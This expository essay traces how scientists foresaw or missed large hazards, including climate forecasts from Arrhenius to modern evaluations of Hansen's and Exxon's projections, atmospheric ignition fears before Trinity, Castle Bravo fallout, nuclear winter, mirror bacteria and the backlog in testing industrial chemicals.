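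None of this alarmed Arrhenius. His colleague Arvid Högbom had calculated that a year's coal burning released about a thousandth of the CO₂ already in the air. Coal, oil and gas together now release more than a hundredth each year. In a lecture that year, Arrhenius predicted that CO₂ would take 3,000 years to double, and he looked forward to descendants living "under a warmer sky".

Other scientists dismissed the idea as faulty, according to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (Weart, 2018). A common objection was that CO₂ already absorbed nearly all the infrared it could, so adding more would change nothing. This would be right if the atmosphere were a single slab, but the heat that escapes to space comes from high up, where the air is thin enough to let it out. Extra CO₂ raises that level into colder air, which gives off less heat. The Earth then loses less energy than it receives and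 warms until the two match again.

### Callendar and Keeling

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, revived the theory in 1938. He collected temperature records from 147 weather stations and found that the land had warmed by about 0.3°C since 1880. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) compared his figures with a modern record that draws on more than 2,000 stations for 1935 and found close agreement. Callendar also selected the most trustworthy old measurements of CO₂ and concluded that atmospheric CO₂ had risen by 6 percent, which air trapped in ancient ice later confirmed.

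Callendar estimated that doubling CO₂ would cause 2°C of warming, according to *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate* (Perkowitz, 2021). A curve that Anderson and colleagues fitted to Callendar's graph gives about 1.6°C. George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, called the match between CO₂ and temperature "rather a coincidence" and said that a non-expert could not appreciate how the atmosphere moves.

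Simpson had a point about the coincidence. By Callendar's own calculation, CO₂ explained only about half of the warming he had found. *The Sky is Rising!* (2011), a commentary in a collection edited by David Archer and Raymond Pierrehumbert, says that human influence probably did not exceed natural variability until the 1970s. Callendar had the right mechanism, but he was a little lucky that the weather seemed to confirm it so soon.

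Callendar assumed that emissions would stay constant, and predicted only 0.16°C of warming by the end of the century. The actual figure was about 0.6°C. When Anderson and colleagues applied the curve from his graph to the actual history of greenhouse gases and air pollution, they got 0.52°C. So his physics was good enough to forecast most of the century's warming, but he did not foresee how much fuel people would burn. He also expected the warming to do good, by helping northern farmers and delaying the next ice age.

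One serious doubt remained, because the ocean holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air and might absorb the extra CO₂. In 1957 the American oceanographer Roger Revelle and his colleague Hans Suess showed that the chemistry of seawater limits how readily it can do so. The next year Charles David Keeling began measuring CO₂ on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from cities and factories. The work started as part of the International Geophysical Year, for which Britain also set up its ozone station at Halley Bay. After a few years, Keeling's readings left no reasonable doubt that CO₂ was building up, though he made no estimate of warming.

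### A column of air in a computer

In 1963, the German meteorologist Fritz Möller cast serious doubt on the theory. He found that small changes in the assumptions greatly altered the estimated warming from doubled CO₂. Mitchell, in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*, quotes his conclusion that the whole idea "becomes very questionable".

Möller had balanced the heat arriving at and leaving the ground. In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a computer model to balance heat throughout a whole column of air. The model included radiation passing between the ground, each layer of air and outer space, and rising air, which cools the ground by carrying heat upwards. When they held relative humidity constant, as Arrhenius had, the extreme results disappeared.

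The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021), published when Manabe won a Nobel Prize, gives his model's results. Doubling CO₂ from 300 to 600 parts per million (ppm) warmed the surface by 2.36°C, and halving it cooled the surface by 2.28°C, which fits Arrhenius's rule. The model could also be tested, because extra CO₂ warmed the lower atmosphere but cooled the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both.

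By 1979 several groups had three-dimensional climate models, and the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney whether to believe them. The panel's report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), estimated that doubling CO₂ would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The panel looked for effects that might cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, but found none strong enough. The report's foreword said that the ocean would slow any visible change, and warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

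In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, also gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

### From concentration to temperature

Climate scientists now split the calculation in two. They first work out the *radiative forcing*, which is how far a change in the air upsets the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off. The standard approximation for CO₂, in watts per square metre, is:

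forcing = 5.35 × ln(*C* ÷ *C*₀)

Here *C* is the new concentration, *C*₀ the old one, and ln the natural logarithm. For a doubling, ln 2 is 0.693, so the forcing is 3.7 watts per square metre. The logarithm expresses Arrhenius's rule. Going from 280 to 420 ppm adds 2.2 watts per square metre, while the same increase from 420 to 560 ppm adds only 1.5.

Before industry the concentration was about 280 ppm. At Mauna Loa it averaged about 427 in 2025, which gives:

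5.35 × ln(427 ÷ 280) ≈ 2.26 watts per square metre

That is 61 percent of the forcing from a doubling. So if a doubling eventually warms the planet by 3°C, today's CO₂, held at its present level for centuries, would warm it by about 1.8°C.

The Earth has warmed by roughly 1.4°C so far. Warming lags behind the rise in CO2 because the oceans heat up very slowly. The remaining warming isn't inevitable, since the CO2 concentration would slowly fall if emissions stopped. The comparison is also rough, because other greenhouse gases add to the warming effect and particle pollution reduces it by reflecting sunlight. For most of the past 150 years, these two effects roughly cancelled out.

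### Marking the old forecasts

Forecasts of this kind take decades to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections published from 1970 onwards with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten matched the observations within the margin of uncertainty, four forecast too much warming and three forecast too little.

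A temperature forecast can be wrong because the physics is wrong or because the modeller misjudged how much CO₂ and other pollution people would emit, which depends on economies and governments. Callendar's forecast for 2000 failed for the second reason, which is not a flaw in the climate model.

So Hausfather and colleagues ran a second test, which compares warming with forcing instead of with time. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.9°C while the forcing rises by 2 watts per square metre. A doubling of CO2 adds 3.7 watts, so the warming per doubling is 0.9 × 3.7 ÷ 2, or about 1.7°C. This figure is lower than the eventual 3°C because the oceans are still warming. The researchers calculated it for every projection and for the real world, and 14 of the 17 projections passed.

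James Hansen of NASA presented the best-known forecast to the US Congress in 1988. Of its three scenarios, the one he thought most plausible has overestimated the warming since then by about 54 percent. Forcing in that scenario also rose 27 percent too fast, largely because he expected more methane and more halocarbons, which include the CFCs that the Montreal Protocol later restricted. Even after allowing for the error in forcing, these figures imply that his model warmed about a fifth too much. That was within the margin of error, so the projection passed the second test.

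A pass is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, particularly when the margins are wide. Some of the 1970s forecasts also passed the temperature test partly because two errors offset each other. Ignoring how slowly the oceans warm made the forecasts too warm, and leaving out every greenhouse gas except CO₂ made them too cool. One 1971 model failed both tests because it greatly underestimated the effect of CO₂. Still, nearly all the forecasts were much more accurate than an assumption of no change would have been. Those from the 1970s are especially impressive because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades.

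### Exxon's forecasts

The oil company ExxonMobil made forecasts of similar quality. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found 16 projections in internal memos and scientific papers that the company's scientists wrote between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that those scientists built or ran, mostly with academic partners, and four came from outside research. The 16 projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.04°C.

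Supran and colleagues used the same two tests as Hausfather and colleagues. Both teams also calculated a skill score, on which 1 means a perfect forecast and 0 means a forecast no better than assuming no change.

| | Projections | Passed on temperature | Passed on warming for a given forcing | Average skill on temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and government scientists | 17 | 10 | 14 | 0.69 |
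| Exxon's scientists | 16 | 10 | 12 | 0.67 |

Exxon's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. Yet in 2000 the company's chief executive publicly wrote that nobody yet understood the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". Two of the study's three authors have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, but others developed the scoring method and the forecasts are documented.

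Exxon's research is some of the best evidence that the makers of a hazardous product can understand its effects. But Exxon did not discover those effects. Its earliest projection dates from 1977, ten years after Manabe and Wetherald's paper. The lead industry had held back the discovery of lead's dangers by paying for nearly all the research on lead. Exxon's public doubts could not do the same for warming, because university and government scientists knew just as much as the company did.

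### One civilisation, both smoke and instruments

An optimist would be most encouraged that so much of the science came from the same industrial growth as the emissions. Arrhenius spent up to a year on calculations that a computer could later do in moments, and nobody could have run Charney's three-dimensional models by hand. Drilling teams in Antarctica brought up ice containing air bubbles up to 800,000 years old, which show that CO₂ never rose much above 300 ppm until the industrial age.

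Testing Manabe and Wetherald's most distinctive prediction required satellites, and therefore rockets and electronics. Satellites have measured air temperature at different heights since the late 1970s, and the stratosphere has cooled while the air below has warmed, as they predicted. Ozone loss explains part of the cooling in the lower stratosphere. Higher up, CO₂ is the main cause, as Benjamin Santer and colleagues confirmed in 2023.

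Yet the first good calculation needed very little of this. Arrhenius worked with a pencil, weather charts and measurements of moonlight. The estimates from Arrhenius to Manabe came from studying the Earth's air, though Sagan gave the study of Venus some credit for our understanding of greenhouse warming. Advanced instruments mostly confirmed the forecast and narrowed its range, which mattered a great deal to anyone deciding whether to believe it.

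Dating the forecast to 1896 also gives the forecasters somewhat too much credit. Arrhenius discovered an effect that he thought was pleasant, and Callendar still thought so more than forty years later. To recognise the hazard, scientists also had to work out what several degrees would do to harvests, coasts and ice sheets, and notice that the warming would take a century or two rather than three thousand years. Few put these together before the 1950s and 1960s.

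British industry already ran on coal in the early nineteenth century. Counting from then, the detection lag was about 90 years to Arrhenius and about 170 to the Charney report in 1979, both longer than the lag for tobacco or lead. But people burned so little fuel for most of that time that the world had warmed by only about 0.3°C by 1979, so the forecast still came early compared with the damage.

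### What the models still get wrong

Clouds are the main reason the range around Charney's 3°C took four decades to shrink. They both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and they are far too small for a global model to represent individually, so modellers have to approximate them, and their approximations differ. More detail has not always helped. Some of the newest generation of models were so sensitive to CO₂ that RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, argued in 2021 for screening them out of official projections.

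Part of the recent heat has also been hard to explain. In 2023 the global average temperature beat the previous record by about 0.17°C, and 2024 was hotter still. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that comes every few years, was partly responsible. But Helge Goessling and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2025 that El Niño and the known human causes left about 0.2°C of the 2023 heat unexplained. They traced this to a shortage of low clouds, which made the Earth darker, so it absorbed more sunlight.

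Nobody has settled why the clouds thinned. Cleaner air may be one cause, because particles of sulphur pollution reflect sunlight and help form bright clouds. Since 2020 an international rule has sharply cut the sulphur in ships' fuel, and China has cleaned up its power stations. Bjørn Samset and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the clean-up in East Asia had added about 0.07°C to global temperatures. Hansen and colleagues argued the same year that the shipping rule had a much larger effect than most other researchers think, and that doubled CO₂ would eventually warm the planet by about 4.5°C instead of 3°C. Natural variation may explain some of the loss. The warming itself may also have thinned the clouds, which would be the most worrying explanation because further warming would then remove more cloud.

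The dispute over whether doubling CO₂ would cause 3°C of warming matters more than the one over a tenth or two of a degree in a single year, which does not undermine the forecast. If Hansen is right, today's CO₂ would eventually warm the Earth by about 2.7°C rather than 1.8°C. Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues also reported in 2025 that the surplus of energy the Earth absorbs had more than doubled in about twenty years, faster than they had expected from models. Scientists found this hazard very early, but in 2026 they still disagree about how large it is.

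### Emissions since the warning

Even a perfect forecast would not have limited the harm by itself. About two thirds of all CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels have come since the Charney report of 1979, and more than half since 1990. These shares would be somewhat lower if they included emissions from clearing forests, because much of that clearing happened earlier. The concentration of CO₂ in the air was about 337 ppm in 1979, 57 ppm above its preindustrial level. By 2025 it had risen by another 90 ppm.

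## Nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria: dangers worked out in advance, and dangers missed

Climate scientists could check their forecasts against a planet that warmed by a fraction of a degree per decade, and correct their mistakes along the way. But only foresight helps against a danger that could do its worst damage the first time it appears. Physicists considered a possible danger of this kind in 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb. Biologists raised another in 2024 about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made.

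### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. One of the group, Edward Teller, hoped that the heat of fission could also start fusion, in which light nuclei collide and release energy as they rearrange. He then asked whether a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei fuse in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If this heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

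Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory that built the bomb, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an expert on the reactions that power stars, did the calculation. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller soon agreed. The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

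A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the argument compares two rates, because a fire spreads only if each newly burning patch produces heat faster than it loses it. In very hot air, colliding nitrogen nuclei would produce the heat. But the nuclei also pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air lets these rays through, so most of the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby.

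Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every sufficiently violent collision caused a reaction, and that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic of the likely ones. Even then, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter. The lowest value they found was 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees.

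The real safety margin was much larger than a factor of 1.6, because a bomb heats the air around it to only a few million degrees. The bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because the fast particles from each reaction would escape a smaller ball before sharing their energy. Heating that much air to 100 billion degrees would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

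The report's conclusion still left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

Bethe (1946) made the case to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and added a comparison with stars. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, much hotter than the air around a bomb, and stars contain the same elements as air and water. Yet the main reactions there take millions of years to use up their fuel. Bethe also denied that he was applying the theory beyond the conditions in which it had been tested. The nuclei in question would have less energy than those physicists routinely studied in laboratories, and the theory had passed every test on light nuclei at low energies. He still insisted on a new calculation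 before anyone tested an improved bomb.

In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei directly, using an accelerator built for the purpose. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse even less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, but this reassurance came years after the Trinity test.

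### The chance that the argument is wrong

According to a much-repeated story, Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as putting his limit at about three chances in a million. Horgan reports her figure as one in three million. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Neither number seems to come from the energy balance, which compares heat gained with heat lost and doesn't give a probability.

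A probability would have to include the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the chance of disaster only if its argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

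Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

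A second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, there is one chance in a million that both are flawed. Bethe's argument from the stars gave some of this extra assurance that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, though he considered it only supporting evidence because astronomers' ideas about the temperature inside a star were themselves theoretical.

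In 1954 Los Alamos made a mistake about a similar question, which light nuclei would react in a nuclear explosion. One chance in a thousand may therefore not be too harsh on physicists of this calibre.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, and got 15. By the usual account, the designers assumed that lithium-7, the heavier of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it supplied a great deal of energy. Ord and colleagues use this as an example of a good theory with a bad model, since the physicists knew the relevant physics but left the lithium-7 reaction out of their calculation. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) cautions that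 the US government was still keeping the exact reason for the error secret.

Los Alamos was badly wrong about the likely yield but about right about the worst case, which is also what the 1946 report had tried to work out. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US defence department, describes how the test's scientific leaders asked Los Alamos how large the yield could possibly be. In a telegram that reached them eleven days before the explosion, Los Alamos told them to allow for about 15 megatons, although nobody expected it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had privately assumed an even higher limit when he decided how far away to keep aircraft, and his caution may have saved lives.

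The islanders were nevertheless exposed to radiation, more because the explosion took place on a coral reef than because of its surprising yield. It threw up huge quantities of pulverised coral, which became radioactive and soon fell as fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have received fallout even at the planned yield, because a smaller explosion would have produced a cloud of nearly the same height and width. A 7-megaton test that April, for example, sent its cloud up 29 kilometres.

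The test's commanders knew about fallout and had discussed Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 180 kilometres away, at a briefing the night before. They concluded that the winds would take too long to carry anything dangerous there. The forecast for the important upper-level winds was off by only about 10 degrees, an ordinary error that the plan had not allowed for, though the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission later blamed an unexpected change in the wind.

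Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders were overexposed. The military evacuated 236 of them, but those on Rongelap waited two days while radioactive debris settled around them. A Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, was 14 miles outside the official danger area. Its 23 crew members received a dose of about 290 roentgens, more than seventy times the limit for the commission's own staff, and one of them died that September.

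The world learned about the fallout because the boat sailed home. American officials had wanted to control what the public knew about the test, and they refused on security grounds to tell the crew's Japanese doctors what the radioactive ash contained. The secrecy made it harder for outsiders to study a hazard that was already harming people.

### Smoke

For decades nobody calculated what may be the largest danger of nuclear weapons, the effects of smoke from burning cities and forests. A 1975 US National Academy of Sciences study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war covered dust and damage to the ozone layer but left out the smoke.

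In 1982 Paul Crutzen, the ozone chemist, and John Birks published an article on the same subject in the environmental journal *Ambio*. They too began with ozone, but then realised how much would burn. They estimated that smoke could reduce the midday summer sunlight reaching the ground by a factor of 2 to 150. The following year Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues calculated how cold the resulting nuclear winter would be, drawing partly on what they had learned from dust storms on Mars. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war cooled the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C within weeks.

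Their model was a single column of air, without winds or an ocean to keep the land warm. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which they compared to autumn. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disrupt farming across much of Asia, but most of it stayed low enough for rain to wash it out, and the effects were regional. This counted against Sagan's judgment more than against nuclear winter itself, because scattered oil wells don't produce the single enormous column of hot air that rises from a burning city.

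The dispute is still mostly about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere, where soot can block sunlight for years. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes it within days or weeks. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot would rise that high. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, assuming that 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. These results aren't directly comparable because they describe different wars, but they show that the predicted harm depends heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

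The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a fresh assessment requested by the US Congress, shows how little anyone can say with confidence about those effects. The committee examined each step from the explosions to the failed harvests, but it ran no climate models and left out fallout, which was outside its instructions. It found serious gaps in knowledge of how much there is to burn in a modern city, whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. The uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. The committee also criticised many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than today's arsenals could supply. It proposed that modellers start from four cases, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. Ross (2025) reported in *How Would Nuclear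 War Affect Climate?* that scientists remain divided.

In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027. France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against creating the panel.

Scientists identified the danger of nuclear winter in advance, since nobody has fought the war that would cause it. But they made the first calculation 37 years after Hiroshima, when governments already had tens of thousands of warheads. Until then, people had escaped the harm only because no nuclear war broke out.

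A rough estimate would have been possible much earlier. Everyone who had studied the bombing of Hamburg or Hiroshima knew that cities burn, and people had long known that smoke blocks sunlight. The historian Lynn Eden explains part of the delay in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). American war planners based their damage estimates on blast, which they could calculate, and left out fire because they thought it too unpredictable. They had little reason to wonder about the smoke because they had no figures for fire damage.

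### Life in the mirror

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. In all known life, proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody has made one, and when scientists first published a detailed assessment of the danger, they thought making one would take at least another decade.

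That assessment appeared in *Science* in December 2024. In it, 38 scientists from nine countries warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in humans and in a large share of animal and plant species, and they published a technical report of about 300 pages to support the warning. The group included specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease, as well as people who had wanted to build such cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up after studying the risks.

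The argument starts from the fact that living things recognise each other by shape. The immune system detects bacteria with sensors that fit particular bacterial molecules, and many of these sensors would probably not fit the mirror versions. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make effective antibodies, but the enzymes that do the cutting work poorly on mirror proteins. In animal experiments, mirror-image proteins have provoked weak antibody responses or none.

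Mirror bacteria might therefore cause disease without any specialized adaptations for it, if they could feed and multiply inside the body. People with a severe inherited defect in a single part of the immune system can die from microbes that are mostly harmless to other people, and mirror bacteria might evade several parts at once.

The same reasoning applies outdoors. The viruses that kill huge numbers of ordinary bacteria must use a bacterium's machinery to copy themselves, and mirror machinery could not read their genes. Amoebae and other microscopic predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, or swallow them without being able to digest them. With so few natural enemies, the bacteria could spread through soil and water and keep infecting new hosts. Doctors might find drugs that worked in people, but nobody could treat all the world's forests and wild animals.

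Mirror bacteria could plausibly grow even though most food is of the wrong hand for them. According to the technical report, some common nutrients have no handedness, so both kinds of life can use them. That doesn't show how fast mirror bacteria would grow in a lung or a field, where ordinary bacteria would compete for the same food. Some immune defences may also work regardless of handedness, and nobody knows how much protection they would give. The warning is therefore more convincing about which defences would probably fail than about what would happen next.

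Other critics worry about the effect on research. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could become useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China who works on such molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are still a remote prospect and that fear of them should not stop this work. The 38 scientists had asked researchers not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. They had not asked for work on mirror molecules to stop. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether any research that stops short of a living cell should also be off limits.

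Scientific bodies responded quickly. In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar in California, where a 1975 conference had dealt with the safety of genetic engineering, and many of them signed a call not to create mirror organisms. Further meetings followed that year at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and in Manchester. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among the threats it considered when setting its Doomsday Clock. None of these bodies can forbid a laboratory to make mirror organisms, so for now restraint depends mostly on scientists and their funders.

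In 2010 the magazine *Wired* reported on scientists who worried that mirror cells would have no natural predators. Immunologists, ecologists and researchers who hoped to build the cells did not examine the possible dangers together in detail until 2024.

### What made foresight possible

In 1942 Teller asked a precise question, whether one kind of reaction could spread through the air, and a physicist could answer it with a calculation. The Academy's question in 1975, what all the worldwide effects of a nuclear war would be, was much more open. Answering it required first thinking of every way such a war could do harm, and the experts didn't think hard enough about smoke. People are more likely to overlook a danger when it falls between specialities. Predicting nuclear winter required knowledge of bomb physics, fires and atmospheric science, and identifying the danger of mirror life required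 even more fields.

A precise question also needs a theory good enough to answer it. Physicists understood collisions between light nuclei so well that they could exaggerate every danger and still show that the reaction would die out. Biologists can't do this for mirror bacteria. Their predictions range from catastrophic to harmless depending on what they assume about immunity, predators and food, and they have no established equation for working out which is closer to the truth. The case for stopping therefore rests partly on the benefits we would give up. These seem small, since chemists can make many of the useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

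People must also be free to act on the answer. Mirror bacteria are an unusually easy case, because no company sells them and no army depends on them. Bravo's scientists had much less freedom. They were ready by late February 1954, and the weather would have been somewhat better on the 27th or 28th, but they were under orders not to fire before 1 March. They did have some power to cancel tests. After Bravo's success made another device obsolete, Ogle and the test's scientific director, Alvin Graves, cancelled that device's explosion, although it was already assembled on site. It is harder to know what the physicists of 1942 would have done if Bethe's calculation had come out the other way, since they feared that Germany might build the bomb first.

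Nobody can confirm such a success by experiment, the way balloon measurements confirmed Molina and Rowland's prediction about CFCs. The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, but that is weak evidence of how safe it was. Even if the risk had been one in ten, the physicists would probably have survived and felt vindicated. If the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have been left to learn from it, so survivors can only ever observe that the test ended safely.

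Ord and colleagues describe how this problem affected the safety case for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The case relied partly on the observation that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only observe a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. They repaired the argument and still found the risk tiny, but by then the accelerator had been running for five years.

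Scientists can test the separate steps of an argument. The Oak Ridge measurements did this for nitrogen, and biologists can expose immune cells to harmless mirror molecules to see which ones the cells recognise. But no such experiment would show how a living mirror bacterium would spread. If the moratorium holds, nobody will ever be able to prove whether it prevented a disaster or the fear was exaggerated.

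## Industrial chemicals and medicines: whether testing keeps up with output

Mirror bacteria got a 300-page risk assessment before anyone had created such bacteria. Industrial chemicals usually get far less attention, and companies register thousands of new ones every year. The cases so far are all hazards that people found. Comparing how fast substances reach the market with how fast anyone tests them helps us judge how many hazards people miss.

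### Counting the chemicals

In 2020 Zhanyun Wang and colleagues combined 22 official inventories, from the European Union and 18 other countries, and counted about 350,000 registered chemicals and mixtures, up to three times as many as earlier estimates. According to a University of York summary, about 120,000 of them have no CAS number, the code chemists use to identify a substance, and companies keep the identity of 50,000 of these confidential. Another 75,000 or so are polymers, mixtures or complicated products such as those refined from oil, and often nobody knows exactly what they contain. The count leaves out pesticides and medicines, and few countries in Africa or Latin America had an inventory to include.

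But companies may no longer make every chemical they once registered. *Toward Product Safety and Circularity* cites a 2019 United Nations estimate that 40,000 to 60,000 industrial chemicals are in commercial use. *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?* (Muir, Getzinger and colleagues, 2023) reports that only about 4,600 exceed 1,000 tonnes a year. Even these lower figures are much larger than the number of chemicals that governments track. Of the factory emissions registers compared in *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers (PRTRs) as a Cornerstone*, the American one has the broadest coverage, with 799 chemicals and 33 wider categories.

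Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022) argued in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* that testing is falling behind. They used the planetary boundaries framework, in which scientists try to set a safe limit for each of nine pressures on the Earth. For climate change, the measure can be the amount of CO₂ in the air. Most synthetic chemicals have no natural level to compare with, and they can do harm in so many ways that no single measurement covers them. Persson and colleagues therefore considered humanity over the limit when production and releases of these chemicals grow faster than the world's capacity to assess and monitor them.

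Chemical production has grown 50-fold since 1950. Companies registered nearly 70,000 new substances within a decade (fifteen years, according to the University of York), or roughly 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Testing is much slower, even under the EU's strict REACH law, which took effect in 2007 and makes companies submit safety data. By the end of 2020, the law's register held over 12,000 substances that companies sold in amounts above a tonne a year and that needed full safety data. Regulators had assessed or were assessing about 2,400 of them, or 20 percent.

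### Is the backlog as bad as it looks?

Kunnas (2022) objected in *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary"* that this argument describes the limits of society's screening system, not of the planet. Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022) agreed in *Response to Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space"* that they had not shown where a numerical boundary lies. Other scientists later put the boundary at zero, which would allow only fully tested substances. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the 2022 paper, call that limit unattainable in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*.

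This dispute has less bearing on whether knowledge keeps pace with technology, because Kunnas agrees that testing is behind and wants no new chemicals on the market until regulators have cleared the backlog.

A more serious problem is that a count treats all chemicals alike. Persson and colleagues cite a study of more than 12,000 chemicals in European waters, in which 15 of them accounted for nearly 99.5 percent of the estimated toxic pressure on wildlife. If harm is that concentrated, regulators could leave most chemicals untested with little added harm, provided they test the right ones. But the estimate depends on the available toxicity data, so it could miss a harmful chemical that nobody has tested properly.

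The European backlog has also shrunk. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) now screens substances in groups instead of one at a time. ECHA announced that it had screened 6,000 substances since 2019, including almost all of the 4,100 that companies made or imported in amounts above 100 tonnes a year (reprinted in IEU Monitoring, 2024). About 60 percent needed no further action, and about 1,900 might need new controls.

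That is roughly 1,200 substances a year, compared with at most 240 a year in REACH's first decade. The 10,000 substances still waiting in 2020 would have taken more than forty years at the old pace, but would take about eight at the new one. However, screening is less thorough than a full assessment. For more than two thirds of the 1,900 suspect substances, ECHA still needs more data to confirm any hazard.

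### PFAS, the forever chemicals

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic substances with carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in chemistry. These bonds help PFAS repel water and grease and withstand heat. As with CFCs, the stability that made PFAS useful also lets them persist in the environment.

The American company 3M began making PFAS in the late 1940s. From 1951 DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. In 1956 3M launched Scotchgard, a stain repellent for fabrics that later depended on a related substance, PFOS.

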